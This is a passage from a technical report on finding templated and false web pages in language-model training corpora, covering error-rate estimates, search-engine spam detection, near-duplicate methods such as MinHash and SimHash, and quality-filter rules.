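If 5% of claims on human-written pages and 10% of claims on AI-written pages were false, the overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.75% as the AI share rose from zero to 35%. But with about 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by 3.5 points. The expected correlation between AI share and error rate would be only about 0.14, and a study of this size would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of finding it significant. Dolezal and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.16, so their result doesn't rule out AI-written pages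 having twice the error rate of human-written ones. The test therefore can't support their suggestion that factual accuracy may not be a concern at present.

Comparing flagged pages with unflagged pages would have been more informative than comparing months. The scoring also tends to miss the kind of error that templated pages make, because only refuted claims counted as errors. No reliable source gives Edda Marlowe's net worth, so an annotator would have to mark the invented $4 million as lacking evidence, and it would not raise the error rate.

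An appendix to the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) gives error rates for whole documents. A language model judged 10,000 documents from each source and found a factual error in 1.81% of the real ones. It returned "undefined" for another 31.44%, presumably because they contained nothing it could assess. Excluding those raises the rate to 2.6%. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), an earlier paper with the same table, gives an error rate of 15.09% for synthetic documents from a model trained at a scale of 200 billion tokens.

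The 15.09% figure comes from synthetic documents written by a research model that was learning to produce its own training data. Publishers mostly use commercial chatbots, which are probably more accurate, so 15.09% is not an estimate for AI-written web pages. The 1.81% figure for real documents is likely too low, because the judge would probably miss a false but plausible birthday for an obscure person.

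### Pages that are both templated and false

No published study appears to have counted pages that are both templated and false. Pew, Visokay and colleagues, and Graphite measured AI authorship. Dolezal and colleagues also measured accuracy, but not templating. Yang's figures cover errors in all kinds of documents. Multiplying one study's share by another's would not give a reliable estimate, because templated pages may well be false more or less often than other pages.

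An auditor can estimate the number directly. Suppose they sample 20,000 documents and search the entire corpus for near-duplicates of each one, since a sample of that size from several billion documents will seldom contain two pages from the same template. They find that 1,000 of the sampled documents, or 5%, come from templates. They then check the claims on 300 of these templated pages, chosen at random, and find a false statement on 60, or 20%. The estimate is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1% of the corpus, with a margin of about 0.2 percentage points either way.

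The margin depends on the pages being largely independent of one another. It would be quicker to pick ten templates and check 30 pages from each, but pages from one template often share the same false sentence, like the praise for every hospital. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of pages checked, $m$ is the number from each template, and $\rho$ measures how alike pages from one template are, with 1 meaning that either all of them are false or none are. With $n = 300$, $m = 30$ and $\rho = 1$, the 300 pages are worth only ten. The margin grows to about 1.2 points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

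The auditor should also report the claims they could neither confirm nor refute. If another 90 of the 300 pages contained at least one such claim but no refuted ones, between 20% and 50% of templated pages would contain a false statement. Templated pages with false statements would then make up between 1% and 2.5% of the corpus, before allowing for sampling error.

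## Detecting generated spam with the methods search engines developed

A sample can show roughly how many templated pages a corpus holds, but an auditor who wants to remove or label them has to find each one among billions of documents. Search engines have faced a similar problem with web spam since the 1990s, when publishers began filling the web with pages meant to attract searchers. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) defines web spam as pages whose sole purpose is to raise a search ranking, without being any more useful to a reader.

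Whether a page is spam depends on the publisher's motive, not on whether the page is templated, machine-generated or false. Spam can therefore be accurate, and publishers can post false claims that they believe. The researchers who developed the methods below measured how well they found spam, bad writing or machine-written text, but did not check whether the pages were true.

### Unusual pages and hosts

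In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (2004), Fetterly, Manasse and Najork of Microsoft proposed looking for statistical outliers, because machine-generated pages often differ from ordinary ones in some measurable way. According to the blog post *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), they used crawls of 150 million and 429 million pages. They found 8.1% spam in a hand-checked sample from the first crawl and 6.9% in one from the second.

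Some of the outliers had very long host names. Search engines gave extra weight to words in a host name, so publishers packed search terms into it. *Survey on Web Spam Detection*, by Spirin and Han, reports that 80 of the 100 longest host names in the study belonged to adult sites and 11 to sites about credit.

Extra host names cost a publisher almost nothing. Manasse, Fetterly and Najork (2006) explain in *Content evaluation*, a patent application describing the same kinds of statistics, that a domain owner can point any number of host names at one machine. A page can then appear to link to many independent sites that are really one server. Their test divides the number of host names a page links to by the number of machines behind them. A page that links to 200 host names on two machines has a ratio of 100, which is suspicious. However, social networks and hosts of personal pages also put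 many names on one machine, so some honest sites are outliers too.

The number of links to a page can also look unnatural. In the patent application's example, 369,457 pages each have exactly 1,001 incoming links, although the overall distribution predicts only about 2,000 such pages.

The variance in word count across a site is the most useful of these statistics for finding templated pages. If it is close to zero, Manasse and colleagues consider the pages likely to be "templatic". The invented pages about Edda Marlowe, Tobias Renn and Priya Calloway have 16 words each, so their variance is zero, and a longer name would raise it only slightly. But Renn's page is entirely true, and a railway's timetable pages could be just as uniform. A publisher can also evade the test by varying the length of the text, and text from a language model usually varies in length anyway.

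Fetterly and colleagues also measured how much the pages on each host changed from week to week. Some spam servers generated new text for every visit, so their pages changed almost completely. Spirin and Han report a figure of 97.2% for detecting the most volatile spam hosts this way, which is presumably the share of flagged pages that were spam. This test would miss a publisher who generates a million pages once and never changes them.

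### Features of a page's text

Ntoulas and colleagues looked at the content of individual pages. They drew a random sample of 17,168 English pages from 105 million that Microsoft's search crawler had collected in August 2004, and labelled each sampled page by hand. They judged 2,364, or 13.8%, to be spam. The share on the web as a whole was probably higher, because the crawler already avoided some spam.

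Many of the features they measured correspond to a particular trick:

| Feature | Publisher's trick | What the sample showed |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the title | Filling the title with search terms | Most pages with 24 or more were spam, but only 1.2% of pages had such long titles |
| Average word length | Running search terms together, as in "freemp3" | Half of the pages averaging 8 letters were spam, and all of those averaging 10 |
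| Compression ratio | Repeating the same text | 70% of pages with a ratio of at least 4 were spam |
| Share of the page's words that are among the 200 most common | Picking random words from a dictionary | Spam was more frequent where the share was low |
| Likelihood of word sequences | Picking random words at their natural frequencies | Spam was more frequent at both extremes |

The compression ratio is a page's size divided by its size after compression with GZIP, a program that saves space by storing repeated text only once. A typical page had a ratio of about 2.

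The likelihood measure uses n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. The probability $P$ of an n-gram is its share of all the n-grams in the corpus. For a page that contains $k$ of them, the score is

$$\text{IndepLH} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\log P(w_{i+1}\cdots w_{i+n}),$$

where $w_{i+1}\cdots w_{i+n}$ is the run that starts at word $i+1$. Random words form rare sequences and therefore get a high score. A low score means that the page consists of very common sequences, and Ntoulas and colleagues think that the spam among such pages mostly repeated itself. A large template could have the same effect, because thousands of copies would make its fixed phrases common in the corpus.

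No feature worked well alone. The compression ratio was the best, but it caught only 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 12.0% of all pages. Calling every page legitimate would have misclassified 13.8%.

The researchers therefore combined the features in a decision tree, a flow chart that an algorithm builds from labelled examples. At each branch, the algorithm chooses the test that best separates spam from other pages. For example, their tree classifies a page as legitimate if it scores below 13.73 on the likelihood of five-word sequences and contains at most 62 of the 1,000 most common words.

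They divided the sample into ten parts, trained a tree on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this with each of the other parts as the test set. They also tried two ways of combining ten trees. Bagging trains each tree on a different random selection of pages and takes a majority vote. Boosting trains the trees one after another, giving more weight to pages that earlier trees got wrong.

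| Classifier | Share of spam that it caught (recall) | Share of flagged pages that were spam (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| Ten trees, bagging | 84.4% | 91.2% |
| Ten trees, boosting | 86.2% | 91.1% |

The boosted trees flagged only 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, or 1.34%. But precision also depends on how common spam is. If only 1% of a corpus were spam, the same error rates would give a precision of

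$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.862}{0.01 \times 0.862 + 0.99 \times 0.0134} \approx 39\%,$$

and most of the flagged pages would be legitimate.

These features would also miss many fluent templates. A page about Edda Marlowe has ordinary words and correct grammar, and it doesn't repeat itself. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes German servers that produced pages without a language model by stitching together grammatical sentences from a large collection. Because the sentences looked normal, the researchers searched for phrases that recurred across pages.

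Ntoulas and colleagues expected an "arms race" with publishers. They argued that detection did not have to be perfect, as long as it made effective spam more expensive to produce than genuine content. That is much harder to achieve now that a language model can write a fluent page for almost nothing.

### Trust that spreads through links

A publisher controls every word on its own pages but has less control over who links to them. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, made use of this with a method based on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. An expert reviews a small set of pages, known as seeds, and approves the good ones. Software then spreads trust from the approved seeds to other pages according to

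$$t = \alpha\,T\,t + (1-\alpha)\,d.$$

Here $t$ is the list of trust scores. The list $d$ gives the approved seeds equal shares of a total of 1 and every other page zero. The matrix $T$ splits each page's trust equally among the pages it links to, and $\alpha$, usually 0.85, reduces the trust at each step. PageRank uses the same formula, except that $d$ gives every page an equal share.

The paper introduces its notation with a web of four pages. Page 1 links to page 2, page 2 links to page 3, and page 3 links to both page 2 and page 4. With a column for each linking page and a row for each page that receives a link, the matrix is

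$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that page 1 is an honest new blog, page 2 is a university, page 3 is a message board, and page 4 is a spam page whose owner has posted a link to it on the board. The expert approves only the university, so $d = (0, 1, 0, 0)$. The formula becomes four equations:

$$t_1 = 0, \qquad t_2 = 0.85\left(t_1 + \tfrac12 t_3\right) + 0.15, \qquad t_3 = 0.85\,t_2, \qquad t_4 = 0.85 \times \tfrac12 t_3.$$

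Substituting the first and third into the second gives $t_2 = 0.15 + 0.36125\,t_2$, so $t_2 \approx 0.235$. The other scores follow from it.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New blog | 0.038 | 0 |
| 2. University | 0.134 | 0.235 |
| 3. Message board | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| 4. Spam page | 0.102 | 0.085 |

TrustRank ranks the university first instead of the message board, which is first under PageRank. But TrustRank still gives the spam page more trust than the honest blog, which gets none because nobody links to it.

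Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. One of them reviewed 1,250 candidate seeds and approved 178, accepting only sites controlled by an identifiable organisation, such as a university or company. The researchers sorted the sites into 20 groups by score and examined a sample from each. The top five groups by TrustRank contained virtually no spam, whereas almost 20% of the second-highest group by PageRank was spam. The method could not separate good sites from bad among the more than 13 million that had no incoming links.

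Publishers can also gain links by deception. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe "honey pots", pages that offer something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation, but also contain hidden links to spam. Spirin and Han add that spammers buy expired domains to benefit from the previous owner's reputation.

The choice of seeds also matters. *Topical TrustRank*, a later version that calculates trust separately for each topic, reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1% compared with the original TrustRank.

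An auditor could use trust scores to find anonymous sites to check more closely. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that a site's facts are correct. The unofficial $6 million figure for Simone Biles appeared on several well-known websites, which would probably have scored well.

### Google's rules and why demoted pages stay in crawls

Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a ranking change that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. The change lowered the rankings of sites that copied others or added little value for users. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) connected it with content farms such as eHow, which produced articles based on popular searches. eWeek's *Google Algorithm Change Targets Content Farms* notes that Google had not named any content farms. eHow's owner, Demand Media, reported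 no material net effect on its business.

That April, Google (2011) extended the change to English-language searches worldwide and began using data on which sites people blocked. By August the change, now called Panda, had reached other languages. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reports that it typically affected 6% to 9% of queries in most of them.

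Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced policies against "scaled content abuse", which covers many templated pages, and against the abuse of expired domains and of a site's reputation. According to Google's guidance on generative AI, using it "or other similar tools" to make many pages without adding value may break the rule on scaled content, so the rule is not limited to language models. The criterion is value to users, which only partly overlaps with accuracy, since someone looking up Edda Marlowe's fortune might be satisfied with a false figure.

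Google has since revised its general definition of spam. An earlier version described spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate search systems to rank highly. The trade publication Search Engine Roundtable reported in March 2025 that the definition's emphasis had shifted from content to practices. The current policy also covers attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. This addition was in place by May 2026, when a blog post by the company iTechManthra, *Google Just Quietly Redefined “Spam” for the AI Search Era* (2026), discussed it.

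Google (2024) warns that sites that break its policies "may rank lower in results or not appear in results at all". *Web Spam Detection* (2009), an encyclopedia entry, lists lowering a page's rank, deleting it from the index and no longer crawling it as separate responses. All three affect only the search engine's own service and leave the page on the publisher's server. Common Crawl chooses what to fetch with its own link-based scores, so a page that Google demoted in 2011 could be in a training corpus today.

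Demotion can still help indirectly, although it doesn't remove the copies in older crawls. A site that loses visitors earns less from ads, so its owner may close it or stop adding pages. Fewer people will also discover the site and link to it, which could lower its rank in Common Crawl.

### Detectors of machine-written text

In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020) tested whether software that detects machine-written text could also find badly written pages, without needing labelled examples of bad pages. OpenAI had trained one of the detectors to recognise the output of its 2019 model GPT-2. The other used GLTR, a method that measures how highly a language model ranks each word of a text among its predictions.

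The team ran the detectors on 500 million English pages from Common Crawl. For each detector, they set aside pages under 7,500 characters and picked the 35 pages with the lowest scores for machine authorship, 35 from the middle and the 35 with the highest. Two people rated the language of each page as incomprehensible or illogical (0), comprehensible but poorly written (1), or reasonably well written (2). The team then compared these ratings with the detectors' scores and with those of a spam classifier.

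| Pages chosen with | Detector's correlation with ratings (95% interval) | Spam classifier's correlation on the same pages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.31 to 0.58) |
| GLTR | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.84) | 0.50 (0.32 to 0.66) |

The detectors clearly picked up bad writing, but the comparison favoured them. Bahri and colleagues trained the spam classifier on emails from the company Enron, and spam emails differ a lot from spam web pages. They also chose the test pages from the extremes and the middle of each detector's scale, which tends to raise that detector's correlation. A classifier like the one Ntoulas and colleagues built for web pages may well have done better.

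When the researchers read the pages that OpenAI's detector scored highest, they found apparent machine translations, sites selling essays, strings of search terms, and adult pages with hidden paragraphs of nonsense. So in 2020, text that looked machine-written was often bad. Today's language models write clear, grammatical prose, which a detector trained on GPT-2's output may miss and a newer one may recognise. In either case, the score is a poor measure of how well the page is written.

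As a rough measure of the change, the share of .com pages that the Pew study's detector flagged was more than eight times as high in early 2026 as in early 2021. Even if every page flagged in 2021 was gibberish, and gibberish is just as common now, it would make up only about 12% of the pages flagged in 2026.

Templated pages pose another difficulty. In a study by He and colleagues, the detector Binoculars misclassified many lists, privacy notices and short texts. The researchers got better results by scoring at least 15 pages from a site and classifying the site as a whole. After training on one group of sites, this method correctly classified every site in another group, and it did equally well when the groups were swapped. The test was fairly easy, since the 120 sites were either mostly human-written or made with an AI website builder.

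But He and colleagues first discarded short pages, pages with a high proportion of lists or tables, and pages that shared text with others on the same site. These filters make sense for finding AI-written prose, though they would also discard many templated pages. A site built entirely from one template might not have 15 pages left to score.

### What a corpus builder can reuse

Corpus builders mostly work with page text and URLs, while search engines also see how people use their results and can recheck a site at any time. Some of the search engines' older spam-detection methods use only data that corpus builders already have.

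| Method | Data it needs | Use for a corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the host name | Addresses | Easy, if each document keeps its address |
| Variance in word count | Text and addresses of many pages from each site | Easy before sampling or removing duplicates |
| Compression and word statistics | Text | Easy at any stage |
| Title length, text inside links | HTML | Possible only before text extraction |
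| Change between visits | Several copies of a page | Limited to pages in more than one crawl |
| Number of host names per machine | Network addresses | Unreliable for old crawls if looked up now |
| TrustRank | Links and reviewed seeds | Possible for whole domains with Common Crawl's web graph |
| Blocked sites, clicks | Records of user behaviour | Generally unavailable |

The lack of detailed link data may matter less than it seems. Spirin and Han describe a study that got excellent results from newer learning algorithms and content features that are easy to compute, and adding PageRank barely improved them. That study came before fluent machine-written spam, though, so links and other evidence about the source may be more useful now.

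An auditor who uses links should match each crawl with a link graph from about the same time. Common Crawl's graph for June to August 2026 describes domains as they were that summer, but a corpus may contain pages from ten years earlier. If a charity let its domain expire in 2020 and a spammer bought it, a single trust score for the domain would be wrong for some of its pages.

The crawled text may also differ from what visitors saw. Spirin and Han describe cloaking, in which a site shows crawlers one version of a page and people another. They also describe pages that use a script to redirect visitors. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it would store the text of the original page. Opening the address in a browser is therefore not a reliable way to check what a model learned from it.

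## Finding pages made from the same template

The spam features above describe one page or one site at a time, but corpus builders usually find templated pages by comparing the text of pages with one another. Broder, Glassman and colleagues, in *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, calculated that comparing every pair among 30 million pages from 1996 would take about a quadrillion comparisons, and a modern corpus starts from billions of pages. Because comparing every pair is infeasible, the standard methods reduce each page to a short code and look for matching codes.

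### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

Broder and colleagues cut each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of consecutive words, and counted repeated shingles only once. The phrase "a rose is a rose is a rose" contains five runs of four words but only three distinct shingles. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of shingles in two documents, their similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

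the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either. Researchers now call this the Jaccard similarity. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Two pages made from the same 200-word template might differ in all five of its one-word slots, which are spaced well apart. Each page has 196 five-word shingles. Each slot word falls in five of them, so 25 shingles differ and 171 are the same. The similarity is 171 ÷ (171 + 25 + 25), or about 0.77, even though 97.5% of the words are identical. With ten slots, it falls to 146 ÷ 246, or about 0.59.

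Short pages score much lower. The invented pages about Edda Marlowe and Tobias Renn have 12 shingles each and share only "and has a net worth" and "has a net worth of", so their similarity is 2 ÷ 22, or 0.09, although anyone who saw both would recognise the template at once.

### MinHash and bands

MinHash estimates this similarity from a few stored numbers. Each hash function turns every shingle on a page into an effectively random number, and the software stores only the smallest. When two pages are compared, every shingle found on either page is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The pages store the same value exactly when the shingle with that number is on both, so the chance that their values match equals their Jaccard similarity.

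One value says little, so builders use many hash functions and group the results into bands. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of 8, and two documents match if all eight values agree in at least one band. For documents with similarity $s$, the chance of agreement throughout one band is $s^8$, so the chance of a match is

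$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

This gives about 85% for the pages with five slots and 20% for those with ten. The settings target documents that are at least 75% similar, and the probability rises steeply around that point, from 56% for documents that are 70% similar to 92% for those that are 80% similar.

### How chains of matches gather a family

Penedo and colleagues also link chains of matches, so fewer of the ten-slot pages would escape than the 20% chance suggests. If A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. The software then keeps one randomly chosen document from the cluster.

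It is possible to work out how much of a family, meaning all the pages from one template, this would gather. For each hash function, a page's smallest value comes either from the fixed text or from a shingle that touches a slot. If all eight values in a band come from the fixed text, the page matches every other page in the family for which the same is true. For a page with $N$ shingles, $F$ of them from fixed text, the chance of having at least one such band is

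$$1 - \left(1 - (F/N)^8\right)^{14}.$$

With ten slots, $F/N$ is 146/196 and the result is 75%. In a large family, some pages have two or more of these bands and join the groups together, so a family of 1,000 pages would lose about 750. This assumes that no two pages have the same item in a slot. Shared items would create more matches.

| 200-word template | Similarity of two pages | Chance that two pages match | Share of a large family gathered |
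|---|---|---|---|
| 5 slots of one word | 0.77 | 85% | 99.7% |
| 10 slots of one word | 0.59 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 slots of ten words | 0.47 | 3.5% | 34% |
| 20 slots of one word | 0.32 | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The method fails on longer slots because a ten-word slot affects 14 shingles instead of five. It also fails completely if a language model paraphrases the fixed text for every page, since the pages then share almost no shingles and no chain can form.

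Chains can also group documents that are very different. Broder and colleagues point out that successive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is very different from version 1. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues therefore rechecked each cluster, comparing every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents and rerunning MinHash on larger ones with 200 bands of 31 hashes. If that second run used five-word shingles and linked chains as before, it would still group about 95% of a large five-slot family but only 2% of a ten-slot one, so nearly all of the ten-slot pages would go back into the dataset.

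### SimHash and exact substrings

SimHash works with weighted words or phrases, and shingles are optional. Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, tested it at Google on 8 billion pages. It has four steps:

1. List the page's words or phrases and give each a weight.
2. Hash each one into a string of 64 bits.
3. For each bit position, add the weight of every item that has a 1 there and subtract the weight of every item that has a 0.
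4. Write a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. The result is the page's fingerprint.

Suppose the fingerprint has four bits instead of 64, and "born", "net" and "worth" hash to 1011, 0110 and 1100, each with a weight of 1. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the fingerprint is 1110. On a longer page, changing a few words shifts the totals only slightly, and most bits stay the same.

Manku and colleagues treated two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. Precision and recall were both about 0.75. If the 200 words of the example page were all different and had equal weight, changing five would flip about 4.6 bits on average, and changing ten would flip about 6.5. The three-bit limit would therefore miss most pairs of pages from either template.

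*Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) compared a version of Broder's shingling method with SimHash on 1.6 billion pages. Shingling was correct for 86% of the sampled matches between different sites but only 34% of those within one site. However, Henzinger counted two shop pages with the same wording but different products as a wrong match, while someone looking for templates would count them as a correct one.

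More than a quarter of the matches that shingling found came from two databases, one of nucleotide sequences and one on the history of Herefordshire. SimHash matched only three of the sampled pairs from these databases, so shingling was much better at finding templates at these settings.

Exact-substring matching finds long passages that recur word for word. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents in a corpus into one long string and built a suffix array, which lists every position sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The starting positions of repeated passages end up next to each other in the list, so the software only has to compare neighbours. Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens and left the rest of each document in place.

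Evenly spaced slots also get around this. Ten slots divide a 200-word page into fixed passages of about 17 words, and five leave passages of about 33 words, which is probably still under 50 tokens. If the slots are all in the first sentence, the result may be worse than a miss, because the software would delete the long fixed passage below and leave the name and the invented fortune.

*PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish language models, describes a similar step for whole lines. The step counts how often each line recurs within groups of 50,000 documents and targets repeated boilerplate. It has the same weakness, because a line that contains a slot differs from page to page.

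### Pages stitched from repeated phrases

Fetterly and colleagues developed their phrase-level method in 2005 because of the German servers that stitched sentences together. Their crawl of 151 million pages contained over a million pages from that operation, spread over 116,654 host names at a single network address. Each page had a different selection of sentences, so the pages were not near-duplicates.

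The method first removes near-duplicates. *On the Evolution of Clusters of Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004) had found that 29.2% of pages were very similar to others. The method then samples 84 five-word phrases from each remaining page and counts a phrase as popular if it appears in the samples from at least five pages. Finally, it calculates the average number of popular phrases per page for each site.

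Most pages from the German operation had 50 to 80 popular phrases out of 84. The most popular phrases overall were harmless, such as runs of numbers from menus, and the highest-ranked phrase from "fill in the blank" spam was 36th.

This method can find families that MinHash misses. On the 20-slot page in the table, 96 of the 196 shingles are fixed text, so about 41 of the 84 sampled phrases would be popular in a large family. That is well above the average of 30 that Fetterly and colleagues used to select sites for a closer look. MinHash would gather less than 5% of the same family.

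But the sites they selected were not all spam. When they ranked the candidates by number of pages, the German operation came first, a weather site came second, and three database-driven sites were also in the top six. The weather reports used so few terms that the same phrases recurred, but the pages differed enough that the near-duplicate test did not catch them. The researchers also looked for small sets of other pages that together contained all of a page's popular phrases, but they accept that this technique "does not distinguish legitimate from inappropriate uses" either.

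### What removing duplicates did to C4

Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sequence that appeared 61,036 times in C4, even though the corpus's builders had already used a simpler method to remove repeated text. The sequence is praise for wedding designs and contains the phrase "in the field of that make you more inspired", apparently because a slot in the template was left empty.

The near-duplicate search flagged 3.04% of C4's training documents. Most clusters were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents each. Exact-substring matching flagged 7.18% of the tokens.

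To measure how the cleaning affects a model, the team trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The team counted a token as copied if it belonged to a 50-token passage that appeared word for word in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
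|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Either method cut copying about tenfold after one pass. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms the reduction in the same models but warns that no single definition of a duplicate catches every copy. These results concern only wording, so a model that no longer reproduces a page about Edda Marlowe may still give the wrong figure in different words.

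The published search settings look stricter than the paper's examples. According to the appendix, a pair of documents had to have an actual Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which would exclude even the five-slot pages. The excerpts that Lee and colleagues quote from near-duplicate flight pages share only 19 of 66 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.29. Either the full pages contained more shared text or the actual search was looser than the appendix describes.

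### Across all crawls or within each one

A page that stays online appears in many of Common Crawl's crawls, so anyone building a dataset from them has to decide whether to remove duplicates across all the crawls or within each one separately. Penedo and colleagues tried removing them across all 96 crawls, working backwards from the newest and deleting documents that matched one they had already kept. This removed as much as 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored little better on standard benchmarks than one trained with no duplicate removal, although the researchers had expected removing duplicates across all crawls to work better than removing them within each.

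To find out why, they took a single crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that this method had kept, and another on 171 billion tokens drawn from the text it had removed. The removed text produced the better model. The kept text contained more ads, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online and get crawled again, so their 2013 copies matched newer ones and were removed, while much of the junk went offline and was kept because it had no newer copies to match.

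The team therefore tried deduplicating each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of this data did better than the earlier model, which was trained on a sample of the same size, and matched a model trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus.

Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from shrinking clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that shrinking clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They did not test this explanation directly, though it fits their results. When each crawl is deduplicated separately, even a family of templated pages that MinHash groups perfectly can leave one page per crawl, or up to 96 in all.

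Another, lighter method treated every number as 0 when looking for repeated groups of three lines. It lowered benchmark scores compared with within-crawl removal alone. But treating numbers this way could help an auditor who only wants to find templates, because lines that differ only in the numbers used for dates, prices or fortunes would match.

### Recent work on whole clusters

Several recent projects look for groups of related pages that MinHash misses. Li and colleagues found the tax and salary pages in CuraWeb after MinHash had failed to remove them. They measured how close each document was to others using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In some clusters, up to 99.96% of the documents counted as duplicates.

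Embeddings also match distinct documents that share technical vocabulary. To limit this, Li and colleagues score each match and delete a document only if its scores add up to more than 10. The closest kind of match adds 8, so a single match never gets a document deleted. In the highest similarity range, this method lowered the false positive rate from 37.5% to 28.03%, which is still high for a step that deletes text.

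*Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026), on corpora for South Slavic languages, combines the two approaches. It first sorts Wikipedia articles into clusters, then uses MinHash within each cluster to find templated or low-effort articles.

*AICC* describes software that groups pages within a subdomain by their HTML structure instead of their wording, so that a language model has to process only one representative page from each group. Although the purpose is text extraction, an auditor could use the same groups to find templates with long or paraphrased slots. However, posts on a hand-written blog also share one HTML template, so they would be grouped together too.

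### Which claims remain

Suppose a family has 1,000 pages, 200 of which contain a false statement, and the software groups all 1,000 and keeps one at random. That page has a 20% chance of containing a false statement, so the expected share of false pages in the family is unchanged. The corpus loses about 200 false pages, but it also loses about 800 accurate ones.

If the false claim is in the template's fixed text, like the praise for every hospital, the remaining page will contain it. Removing the other pages still reduces the number of repetitions, which affects how strongly a model learns the claim. It does not remove pages from separate publishers that make the same claim in different words, as the many sites did with Matthew Dicks's net worth.

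Removal also deletes accurate pages, which can be valuable. For example, each page in the nucleotide database describes a different sequence. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) reports that nearly all the clusters it examined in official documents centred on a text with boilerplate, often because the law requires certain wording. *Precise Detection of Content Reuse in the Web* (Ardi and Heidemann, 2019) likewise found that copying on the web is often benign, and that 6% to 11% of it is commercial or possibly commercial.

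A corpus builder can label clusters of duplicates without deleting any pages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a European Portuguese corpus with an option to keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster's identity and size. The standard method keeps one document per cluster and gives documents from larger clusters more weight in training, but caps the weight for very large clusters because they may be spam or boilerplate. With the labels, an auditor could sample the largest clusters and check their claims before deciding what to do with them.

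However, cluster labels depend somewhat on the software. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), on an Armenian corpus, compares two programs that use the same 14 bands of 8 but different kinds of shingle. In a sample of 100,000 documents, both programs gave the same result for 99.2% of documents on whether to remove them, but the second program reproduced only 71.9% of the first one's clusters exactly. An auditor who reports cluster sizes should therefore also report the program and its settings.

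## Running quality filters and measuring what they let through

Duplicate removal usually leaves at least one page from each template. Quality filters, which assess each document separately, then determine whether the remaining pages stay in the corpus. Most pipelines check a page's URL before they apply text rules and a trained classifier, and some older ones also measured how predictable the text was.

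### Addresses and text rules

A blocklist contains the addresses of sites that someone has judged bad, usually adult or spam sites. The software discards every page from those sites without looking at the text. A blocklist is the only one of these filters that can use outside knowledge of a publisher, but it misses domains that nobody has listed yet, and a publisher can always buy a new one.

The best-known rules for filtering web text come from C4, a dataset Google built in 2019, and Gopher, a language model DeepMind trained in 2021. Newer pipelines such as FineWeb's still use many of these rules.

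The one-sentence page about Edda Marlowe is too short for either set of rules, and so is Tobias Renn's accurate one. But publishers usually add more text, so suppose that Marlowe's page continues:

> Edda Marlowe was born on 3 May 1974 and has a net worth of $4 million. She grew up with a love of music and began to perform at an early age. Most of her income comes from concerts, recordings and the rights to her songs. She also owns a house near the coast. Fans expect that her fortune will grow in the coming years.

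These are some of the main rules, with the values for this page:

| Rule | Origin | Marlowe's page |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 sentences (5 in some versions) | C4 | 5 |
| No curly brackets, placeholder text or words from a list of obscenities | C4 | None |
| 50 to 100,000 words | Gopher | 65 |
| Average word length of 3 to 10 characters | Gopher | 3.8 |
| A letter in at least 80% of words | Gopher | 95% |
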